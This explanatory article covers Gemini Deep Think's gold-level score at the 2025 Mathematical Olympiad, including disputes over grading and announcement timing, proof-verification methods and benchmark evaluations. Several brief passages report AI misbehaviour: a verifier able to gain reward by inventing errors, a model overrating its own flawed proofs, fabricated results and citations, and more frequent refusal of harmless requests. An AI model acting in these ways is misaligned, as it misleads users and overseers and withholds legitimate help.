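# Gemini Deep Think and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

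## The contest, the official grading and OpenAI's rival claim

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini language models that uses extra computation to explore several lines of reasoning at once before answering. In July 2025, an advanced version built by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. This was the minimum score for a gold medal, and the IMO's president confirmed it. Two days earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced the same score for its own model, based on grading by three former medallists. Google has since used the name Deep Think for several models. The model that scored gold is different from the faster version that subscribers could buy from 1 August.

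### Six problems and a moving gold line

The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Contestants must write a proof, a complete argument that covers every case and can run to several pages. A numerical answer alone is not enough. Each problem is worth seven points.

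Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. The medal boundaries were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), a notice dated 18 July. Three of the six British contestants scored 35, each with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6. Both AI models finished with the same marks on each problem as these three contestants.

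Reports disagree about how many contestants won gold. The IMO's official table, *Results*, lists 72 golds among 630 contestants, or 11.4%, and VOV's *Strong medal finish puts Vietnam 9th at International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) also gives 72. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) gives 67 golds among 630 contestants, or roughly 10%. Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), gives a share of approximately 8%.

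The 8% figure probably reflects the rule of thumb rather than the actual share of golds. The regulations, quoted in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), allow medals for at most half the contestants unless two thirds of the Jury (the assembly of national team leaders) agree to more, and they ask for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 3. Gold would therefore go to one sixth of one half, or 8.3%, of contestants, which in 2025 would have meant about 53 golds. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) counts only 26 students above 35 points, and about 45 more scored exactly 35. The gold cutoff of 35 produced 72 golds, whereas a cutoff of 36 would have produced 26. In 2024 the cutoff was 29. The colour of a medal, including the one a model's score would earn at the boundary, therefore depends partly on how everybody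 else did.

### Proofs for a computer and proofs for a reader

Mathematicians usually write proofs in natural language mixed with symbols, and a person has to read such a proof to check it. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer program can check it line by line. However, somebody must first restate the problem in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, worried about that step shortly before the contest in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion among Lean users opened by Jiang (2025). He pointed out that an AI team can choose how to formalise the question and may privately try several versions until the machine makes progress on one.

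DeepMind used formal methods in 2024. Its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below that year's gold threshold. Experts translated the problems into formal languages beforehand and translated the proofs back afterwards. Students have nine hours for all six problems, while the systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, according to Google's account at the time.

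The 2025 entries were large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, and they worked in ordinary language from start to finish. Such a model can write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good output and penalises bad output to make good output more likely. Dropping Lean removed the need for translators and days of computation, but it also removed the automatic check. People had to judge whether a written proof deserved seven points, and much of the dispute in July 2025 was about whose judgement counted.

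### How the IMO marked Gemini's answers

*IMO 2024 and 2025*, by a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025), describes how students' scripts are marked, a process called coordination. Each problem has a team of coordinators, mathematicians who first try the problem themselves. They must then write a marking scheme that fixes what each kind of partial progress is worth before they see any student's paper. After the exam, the coordinators and the leader of each national team read that team's scripts separately, then meet to settle the marks. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to keep the marks consistent across countries.

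Marking schemes can be quite coarse in practice. In 2024 vEnhance marked a problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The scheme listed eleven items, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, each worth one point, and most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7. On Problem 3 in 2025, vEnhance several times had to call over the problem captain, who leads the team for that problem, to assure a national leader that the scheme really was so strict.

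According to Luong and Lockhart, who coordinated the project, Google's gold model received the official problem statements with no translation step. It was also given some general hints on approaching IMO problems and access to a curated collection of worked solutions. It wrote its proofs within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post that borrows Google's headline, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that the model had no internet connection and no tools, including Lean. Luong and Lockhart report that IMO coordinators then marked the answers by the criteria they used for students, giving full marks for Problems 1 to 5 and none for Problem 6.

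In a statement for Google's announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed that 35 points was "a gold medal score", called the solutions "astonishing in many respects", and said the graders had found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

The IMO confirmed only the text of the proofs, so Google's own statements are the only evidence that the system kept to the time limit and used no tools. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in a closing note that the IMO confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct but did not validate the system, the processes or the underlying model. Dolinar had already said on 19 July, the contest's closing day, before any company had published a result with the IMO's approval, that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power a company had used, whether a human had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce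 the results.

In Jiang's thread on 28 June, Joseph Myers, who compiled the analysis of medal boundaries and writes Lean versions of olympiad problems, had set out conditions for a proper test of prose proofs. He wanted them marked by coordinators who had marked human work on the same problems at the same IMO. He also wanted the AI to decide for itself which attempts to hand in, within length limits like those on a human script. Otherwise, he argued, a system could produce a hundred attempts and its makers could pick the best one. Google's arrangement, as the company described it, met the condition about coordinators, but no outsider could check whether the AI had chosen its own submissions.

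Some people who marked the 2025 papers doubted that the grading of AI solutions was "official". An Australian volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post of 22 July, that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from sending scripts through channels that everyone in charge of the problems and the marking has endorsed. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* makes a similar complaint. The coordinator writes that AI company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for verdicts on the spot, whereas real coordination involves confidential marking schemes, input from leaders and discussion among colleagues. The coordinator adds that no formal agreement governed the companies' participation. As a result, companies are not obliged to publish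 their marks, while contestants' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

Neither writer says that the people with laptops came from Google, although the phrase "officially graded" is Google's and the blog post appeared a day after Google used it. The president's confirmation counts against the objections, as does a Reuters report, carried by GDN Online, that IMO judges certified the results of Google and the other companies that cooperated. The score itself seems reliable, but the objections apply to the claim that coordinators used "the same criteria as for student solutions", since neither Dolinar's statement nor Google's post explains how many coordinators read the proofs or whether they conferred as they do over a student's script.

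The arrangements for 2026 seem to have been stricter. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, said that firms received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to submit by a deadline, and could not intervene while their models worked, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote's model earned all 42 points, compared with 35 each for Google and OpenAI the year before.

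### Three medallists in place of the coordinators

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the company's result on 19 July in a series of posts, which *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces. He wrote that an experimental model had solved the same five problems as Google's and scored the same 35 points. It gave no answer to Problem 6. The conditions he described were much like Google's: the official problem statements, two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet, and proofs in prose. Wei called the system a research model and wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

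OpenAI's proofs were marked differently, with three former IMO medallists grading each one independently. OpenAI counted a score as final only once all three agreed. Wei also published the proofs online.

Thang Luong, who led the technical side of Google's effort, objected that this grading could not support a claim to a medal. *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (Jackson, 2025) reports his argument that OpenAI's graders had not worked from the IMO's official marking guidelines. The objection has some force, because a model with 35 points would have dropped from gold to silver if it had lost a single point on any of the five proofs. The marking schemes are confidential, so outside graders could not know which small omissions the coordinators had decided to penalize, and at least one scheme that year was strict enough to surprise team leaders.

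But a marking scheme mostly determines how many points incomplete work earns. A proof with no gaps should earn seven points under any sensible scheme, so the question is whether OpenAI's published proofs have gaps. One commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* went through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to earn sevens, but complained that OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 was long and repetitive. Another commenter had read some of the solutions and found them complete, though OpenAI's language was odd. These checks were informal, and the first commenter had not worked through Problem 3, but they are consistent with the three medallists' judgment.

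OpenAI's model wrote in a clipped style that dropped much of the usual grammar, which troubled some readers. One participant in Jiang's thread could not follow the proofs and concluded that the score must depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang skimmed several and thought the mathematics was quite clear. Judging by Dolinar's graders, Google's proofs did not have this problem.

Luong's argument about the medal is good, but his argument about the mathematics is much weaker. If "gold medal" means a result confirmed by the IMO's own markers, OpenAI did not have one. Its score of 35 is better described as a credible estimate of what the coordinators would have awarded. Strictly, no AI system received a medal in 2025, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls both companies' golds unofficial.

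Noam Brown, another member of the OpenAI team, and Myers took different views of who should have arranged for the coordinators to mark natural-language proofs. Brown wrote that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest, in Lean. OpenAI was working on reasoning in natural language and declined, and by Brown's account nobody ever approached it about a natural-language option. Myers had written on 28 June that developers who wanted an independent assessment of prose proofs should have been talking to the organisers some time ago.

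### Who announced when

In the same June discussion, Myers predicted that AI teams in a hurry might publish while the people best placed to comment were still busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia, which is roughly what happened.

According to Brown, OpenAI spoke with a member of the IMO's board before publishing, and the board member asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI did so, posting at about 1 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 19 July, which was 6 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," Brown wrote. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, a press report of 21 July, quotes an earlier post in which Brown wrote that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO and had spoken to "one organizer". The two posts are compatible, since a board member may well be an organiser,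 but the later one makes a single conversation sound more like institutional consent.

On the evening of 19 July, Myers reported that the Jury and coordinators generally thought it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the IMO. Myers had talked at the closing party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for Myers to share this view. Myers added that the coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers did not think that OpenAI was among the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO, or that any of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed its proofs.

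Harmonic, a start-up that had tested its own mathematical model on the problems, told its followers that the IMO Board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. Reuters reported the same date. Mikhail Samin, relaying accounts from people at the contest, wrote on X that the companies had agreed to the date at meetings with IMO representatives on 16 July. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, named no date when he explained Google's timing on Monday 21 July. He wrote that the Board had originally asked all AI laboratories to share results only after independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclamation they deserved.

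Hassabis's "all AI labs" is hard to reconcile with Brown's "at no point". Most likely, the request to wait until 28 July went only to the companies involved in the discussions, and OpenAI was not one of them. If so, OpenAI broke no promise, though it could have learned what the others had agreed to by asking more than one person.

Accounts also conflict over whether OpenAI posted before or after the closing ceremony. A coordinator told Samin that the announcement came before it, which would contradict Brown. The other evidence favours Brown. The Australian grader, who was there and thought the companies had behaved badly, says OpenAI posted within an hour after the students received their medals. Myers, who was also critical, complains only that the post came before the closing party. The account that reached Samin probably confused the ceremony with the party. Time zones have added to the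 confusion. The students received their medals at around midnight between Friday and Saturday in California, which would explain why Hassabis wrote of not announcing "on Friday".

Google also published before the agreed date of 28 July. According to the press report of 21 July, it had prepared its results for that date but moved the announcement forward after OpenAI's post. Hassabis wrote that Google now had permission, and Dolinar told Reuters that the IMO had allowed the cooperating companies to publish that Monday. Harmonic waited until 28 July. Google's announcement came two days after the closing ceremony, within the week that the coordinators had wanted for the students.

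## How Deep Think found and wrote its proofs

Almost everything known about how the gold model produced its proofs comes from Google and its staff, who have named the main elements but given few numbers.

### What Google disclosed

Parallel thinking seems to be the most important ingredient. According to Luong and Lockhart, Deep Think develops several possible solutions at once and can combine them, instead of following one chain of thought. Google also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques, on data covering multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. The model's instructions included general hints on IMO problems. Google says only that the model had "access to" a corpus of worked solutions, which could mean that it searched them or that they were in its prompt. A DeepMind post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also mentions "more thinking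 time".

Luong gave more details in an interview, Lam (2025), *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*. He said earlier models had learned mainly from final answers, so his team gathered a very large set of full multi-step solutions and worked with about 30 former competition medallists. Shortly before the contest, the team decided to change the training algorithm, which needed much more computing power than the team had. Luong persuaded three other teams and senior leaders to provide it, and his team had one week to make the change. He described the new algorithm only as grouping four "core formulas" that earlier models had processed separately, which is too vague for anyone to reproduce the algorithm.

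Google has not disclosed how many solutions the gold model develops at once, how it compares or merges them, or what the computing cost. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, complained that no technical description of Deep Think had been published. It is hard to estimate the cost from the 4.5-hour limit, because a company can run many processors at once. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, made a similar point about human teams, without commenting on any particular company's result. He said a team that might miss bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold if its six students could work together or its leader could submit only the best of their six answers.

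The special preparation may have mattered less than Google's announcement suggests. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without the IMO material or the IMO-specific instructions also scored 35 points. If so, the gold model did not need either to reach that score, though it may still have needed the reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data. The preparation may also have helped in ways that the score could not show. vEnhance, who marked Problem 3, saw an unusually large gap in difficulty between the first five problems and Problem 6, so a stronger and a weaker system could easily both score exactly 35.

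### Why parallel attempts need a good judge

Making several attempts in parallel raises the chance that at least one produces a correct proof. For example, if a hypothetical model proved a problem correctly in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%.

The model can submit only one proof, so something has to choose among its attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 20 out of 100 attempts are correct, the judge accepts 18 of them, along with 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 26 accepted proofs, or 69%, are correct. On a harder problem, where only 2% of attempts are correct, about 16% of the proofs the same judge accepts are correct, because there are many more wrong proofs for each correct one.

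Asking the judge to check each proof several times could help if its verdicts are independent. A wrong proof would then pass five checks in a row only once in 100,000 times, while a correct proof would pass 59% of the time, so nearly every accepted proof would be correct.

Shared mistakes break the assumption of independence in both calculations. Attempts by one model tend to begin from the same ideas. A 20% average could come from a model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four, in which case 16 attempts are no better than one. Likewise, if a judge accepts a proof because it has the same misconception as the model that wrote it, it will probably accept the proof again on a second or third check.

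### Three methods published in full

Nobody outside Google knows how Deep Think judges its candidate solutions, or whether it has a separate judge. Three other groups have published complete systems for writing proofs in ordinary language. These show how such a system can work, though none of them is Google's method.

The simplest needs no new training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote a set of prompts that make an existing model check and repair its own work:

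1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves this draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) on reasoning in one call, too few for a typical IMO problem, so this step also gives it a second budget.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, lists the critical errors and the gaps in justification.
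4. The model can review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof and sends it back to the verifier.

The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times. Huang and Yang report that the loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and selected the one it rated best, scores ranged from 21.4% to 38.1%.

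DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the judge as well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded a verifier for predicting these scores. The verifier could still earn the reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing errors, so they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. With this feedback, the meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

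The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer, which also had to assess its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%. A correct proof with an accurate assessment therefore receives 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly identifies its faults and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, which gives the model an incentive to report its failures. Before this training, Shao and colleagues had found that the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

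For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It revises the best proofs to address the criticism, stopping when one passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, according to experts who assessed the proofs for the company. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that this procedure can cost $3,000 per problem.

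The chip maker NVIDIA published the third system, whose official result is from the 2026 contest, not the 2025 one. The system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), uses three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the public one, one trained further on examples of proofs and verdicts, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. Together they write 384 proofs of each problem, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies. The two specially trained versions give each proof 16 verdicts, and the system accepts it only if all 16 are perfect. If no proof passes, the system revises the most promising ones for up to eight rounds. It then chooses which proof to submit based on 48 final verdicts per finalist. The IMO's graders gave the system 30 points, one above the 2026 gold cutoff.

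The NVIDIA team also measured how much the failures of different model versions overlap. On 30 test problems, 128 attempts by the version trained with reinforcement learning produced accepted proofs for 13. Another 128 attempts by the same version raised the total to only 14, whereas using the other specially trained version for those extra attempts raised it to 18.

Its panel of judges was deliberately harsh, accepting about 1% of wrong proofs and rejecting 81% of correct ones, as measured against the verdicts of three outside models. Moshkov and colleagues prefer this balance because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted. Even so, one accepted proof received perfect marks in all 24 verdicts from the three Nemotron versions, although a counterexample refutes it.

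NVIDIA's own verifier gave the 2026 entry roughly 32 points, two more than the official graders did, and a panel of models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did the same. All of the excess came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

### IMO-ProofBench

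While developing the gold model, Google needed to know whether one version wrote better proofs than another. Lucky guesses can earn points on a test that checks only final answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test the team built instead, IMO-ProofBench. It has 60 problems, each worth up to seven points. Most of the 30 basic problems are reworded versions of existing ones. The 30 advanced problems include 18 new ones by IMO medallists, six altered from IMO 2024 and six taken unchanged from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A model cannot recall solutions to the new problems, and rewording existing problems makes their solutions harder to recall.

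Human experts graded the main results. The team also built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. The paper compares the grader's marks with those of experts across 170 internal systems from the IMO project. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

The gold model scored 89.0% on the basic set and 65.7% on the advanced set. Huang and Yang's loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.8% on the advanced set, although it had solved the same number of IMO 2025 problems. It did much better on the public USA problems (52.4%) than on the new ones (17.5%), and Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the system had adapted too closely to familiar material. The gold model's scores on these two groups were much closer, at 69.0% and 61.1%. Google had an advantage because it used the benchmark to guide development,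 which its rivals could not do, but a 41-point lead seems too large for that alone to explain.

The loop's failures show how an unreliable judge can accept flawed proofs. The loop returned a proof for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, each after five successful checks in a row. But it scored only 24.8% of the 210 available points, or 52 points, so at most seven of those proofs can have earned full marks. With up to 100 runs per problem and 30 rounds in each, it had many chances to accept a wrong proof. Yet if its verdicts had been independent, with the hypothetical 10% error rate used above, a wrong proof would have passed five checks in a row somewhere in those 3,000 rounds only about 3% of the time.

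Dang and colleagues call this trap the "Cognitive Well". The solver keeps revising a wrong proof to meet the grader's objections until the grader, usually the same model, finds only minor errors. To avoid this, their system takes a doubtful step out of the proof and has fresh copies of the model try to prove both the step and its negation, without seeing the argument that made it look plausible. When both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts gave theirs more than twice the score of Huang and Yang's loop.

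The gold model was not an outstanding judge of proofs on its own either. Luong and colleagues asked several models to sort proofs into four grades without a reference solution. The gold model chose the right grade 50.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for OpenAI's o3, though its marks were closest to the human ones on average. Its strength at writing proofs therefore probably depends on more than grading finished ones, but Google has not explained what else is involved.

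### Problem 3: an elementary proof

Problem 3 concerns functions f that assign a positive integer to each positive integer. Such a function is "bonza" if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most c times n for every bonza function f and every positive integer n. The answer is 4.

The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) first sets b equal to a, which shows that f(a) divides a^a. So for any prime p, f(p) is 1 or a power of p. Let S be the set of primes p for which f(p) is not 1. Fermat's little theorem, a standard fact about remainders, then shows that for every p in S and every b, f(b) and b leave the same remainder when divided by p.

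If S is infinite, then f(b) − b is divisible by infinitely many primes, so f(b) always equals b. If S is empty, a short argument shows that f(n) is always 1. The difficult case is when S is finite and contains at least one prime.

Let M be the product of the primes in S. Any prime q outside S has f(q) = 1, so q must leave remainder 1 when divided by each prime in S, and therefore by M. Suppose M is greater than 2, and take any prime factor of M − 1. This prime cannot be in S, because M and M − 1 have no common factor. It must therefore leave remainder 1 when divided by M, which is impossible for a prime smaller than M. For example, if S were {3, 5}, M would be 15 and 7 would be a prime factor of 14, but 7 divided by 15 leaves remainder 7, not 1. So M is 2, and S contains only the prime 2.

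Junehyuk Jung, one of the leads of Google's IMO team, praised the gold model's elementary argument, which needs only a prime factor of M − 1 at the stage where *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) uses Dirichlet's theorem. That theorem guarantees infinitely many primes in sequences such as 2, 5, 8, 11, …, and its proof is far beyond school mathematics.

When S is {2}, f(n) is 1 for odd n. For even n, f(n) is a power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1. If 2^k is the largest power of 2 that divides n, then 2^(k+2) is the largest that divides 3^n − 1, so f(n) is at most 4 × 2^k and therefore at most 4n. To show that no smaller constant works, the proof gives a bonza function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 1 for odd n, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n.

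The argument is neat, but the problem was easier than its position in the exam suggests. vEnhance, who usually feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within 4.5 hours, had a full solution about an hour after waking at 5 a.m. The problem was also the only one from 2025 that any public model solved consistently in tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on mathematics contests.

### Problem 6: a wrong start

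Problem 6 is to find the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. The obvious idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. On a 4 by 4 grid this takes six tiles, three on each side.

Five tiles are enough if the uncovered squares are (1,2), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,3), giving the row first. In this layout each letter marks one tile and a dash marks an uncovered square:

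| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | B | B |
| 2 | A | C | C | – |
| 3 | – | C | C | D |
| 4 | E | E | – | D |

The saving comes from the square tile in the middle, with the other four arranged around it like a pinwheel, and it is much larger on bigger grids. The diagonal arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles on an n by n grid, or 4048 for the contest problem, where n is 2025. Evan Chen gives the true minimum as n + 2√n − 3, rounded up if necessary, which is 2112 for the contest problem.

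Small cases are misleading here because the two formulas agree for grids of size 1, 2 and 3, and the diagonal stops being optimal only at size 4. A solver who checks only the smallest grids will find a pattern and may spend hours trying to prove something false. Huang and Yang's loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro found no better answer than 4048, according to Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025*.

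Jung told Ars Technica in July 2025 that the gold model had also started from a wrong assumption. Parallel thinking does little to prevent this kind of error if all the attempts make the same assumption. A good judge could have rejected the resulting proofs but could not have supplied the missing idea. vEnhance wrote after the contest that existing models still could not even find the right arrangement of tiles, let alone prove that it was the best possible.

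## The version sold to the public, and results in programming and visual puzzles

On 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing its gold-medal score, Google made Gemini 2.5 Deep Think available in the Gemini app to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says they get "a fixed set of prompts a day" but doesn't give the number. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI products, put the price at $249.99 a month after a three-month introductory offer.

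The released model is a variation of the gold model, which works for hours on a hard problem. Google's Logan Kilpatrick told followers that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now in the app, then corrected himself, in posts that Willison (2025) reproduces. Google gave the gold model only to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Unlike the gold model at the IMO, the released model could search the web and run code.

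Google has not explained how it made the released model faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes that model's training in almost the same words that Luong and Lockhart used for the gold model. The two models therefore probably share much of their training, and may differ mainly in how long they reason.

### Bronze instead of gold

According to the model card, the released model scored 60.7% on the IMO 2025 problems in Google's internal tests, or about 25.5 points out of 42, 2.5 points short of a silver medal. The card compares this with MathArena's scores of 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for xAI's Grok 4 and 16.7% for OpenAI's o3.

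These figures were not produced in the same way. Deep Think's score comes from single attempts, whereas MathArena had each of the other models write 32 solutions to each problem and select the best, which should have favoured them. But a single Deep Think attempt includes several parallel lines of reasoning, so it may use far more computation than an ordinary model's attempt. Google also arranged the marking of Deep Think's answers, while MathArena marked the rest. Deep Think was probably ahead, but the table does not reliably show by how much.

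Luong and colleagues made a better comparison by testing both versions of Deep Think on the same problems. Human experts marked the proofs, and an automatic grader checked the short answers.

| Test | Released model | Gold model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers (400 problems) | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic (30) | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced (30) | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| Advanced: new problems (18) | 31.7% | 61.1% |
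| Advanced: altered from IMO 2024 (6) | 40.5% | 76.2% |
| Advanced: USA Olympiad 2025 (6) | 52.4% | 69.0% |

The two models scored similarly on the basic proofs, but the gold model scored almost twice as high on the new advanced problems. A test of final answers would have missed most of this gap. It would also have made the released model look ordinary, since Grok 4 scored slightly higher on the short answers, at 73.1%. On the advanced proofs, Grok 4 scored 18.6%, half the released model's score.

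In February 2026, subscribers first got access to a version that Google rated at gold level. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the announcement of an upgrade to a later model, lists "gold-medal level performance" on IMO 2025 among its results. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company averaged four runs and had independent experts check the answers against standard solutions. By then the problems and their solutions had been online for about seven months, so this result is weaker evidence than the July 2025 result.

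### Safety tests

Google DeepMind tests its strongest models for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself. The framework defines capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and early-warning thresholds that a model should reach before those levels. Google DeepMind reports that the released model reached the early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The experts who tested it thought it would help an attacker substantially more than web searches would with some stages of an attack.

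Google had not decided whether the model had reached the capability level itself. Outside testers found that its answers sometimes contained errors that only an expert would notice. As a precaution, Google released the model with extra safeguards: measures to block dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review of suspicious use, and the power to close accounts.

The released model also refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and it scored 9.9% lower on an automated test of following instructions while remaining safe.

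### Epoch AI's evaluation

Google commissioned Epoch AI, a research group, to evaluate the released model's mathematical ability, and Epoch kept editorial control. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* begins with FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of 350 problems with short answers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 has 50 exceptionally hard research-level problems. Because the model was available only in the app, four Epoch employees entered the problems by hand over several days.

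The released model scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Epoch gave credit for nine answers that were clearly right but were not in the requested format. Without them, the scores would have been about 26% and 8%.

Epoch AI attributed the records to better background knowledge and more accurate calculation, rather than to creativity. On one problem similar to those in the benchmark, the model sometimes worked out the answer for small cases and guessed a formula that fitted them, without proving it. This approach is enough for a test that grades only final answers, but it would earn few points at an olympiad.

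Both records are out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

To test proof-writing, Epoch gave the model ten tries at each of two medium-to-hard problems from IMO 2024. The model failed all twenty times. The solutions were already public when Google trained the model, so even a correct proof might have been memorized.

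One was the snail problem that vEnhance had marked. The snail must cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns, with one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and at most one in any column. Each time it meets a monster, it goes back to the top, remembering what it has found. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three.

The model gave this answer in four of its ten tries, but its argument was worthless. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then claimed that a third attempt must succeed, without giving the route. If the monsters lie along a diagonal, the first two attempts do not guarantee success on the third. In four other tries, the model answered 2022.

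The second problem, about an unusual class of functions, was the hardest that AlphaProof solved in 2024. The answer is 2, but the released model gave 1 in nine of its ten attempts. In the remaining attempt, it found an example showing that 2 is possible and then invented a result instead of proving that no larger value is possible.

Epoch also asked two mathematicians to try the model on their own work, and both found it useful. Dan Romik had it search his graduate textbook for mistakes. Many of the errors it reported were spurious, but it caught a real logical error in the commentary on a proof. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems. In six cases it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result, and he concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. Romik's references were mostly sound, so the rate of bad citations may depend on the subject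 or the kind of question.

The model could also fail at simple arithmetic in a word problem. Epoch asked how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, would be needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. Each truck can carry only 26 whole stones, so three trucks can carry 78 and the job needs four. The model answered three, which is the total weight of 6,000 pounds divided by 2,000.

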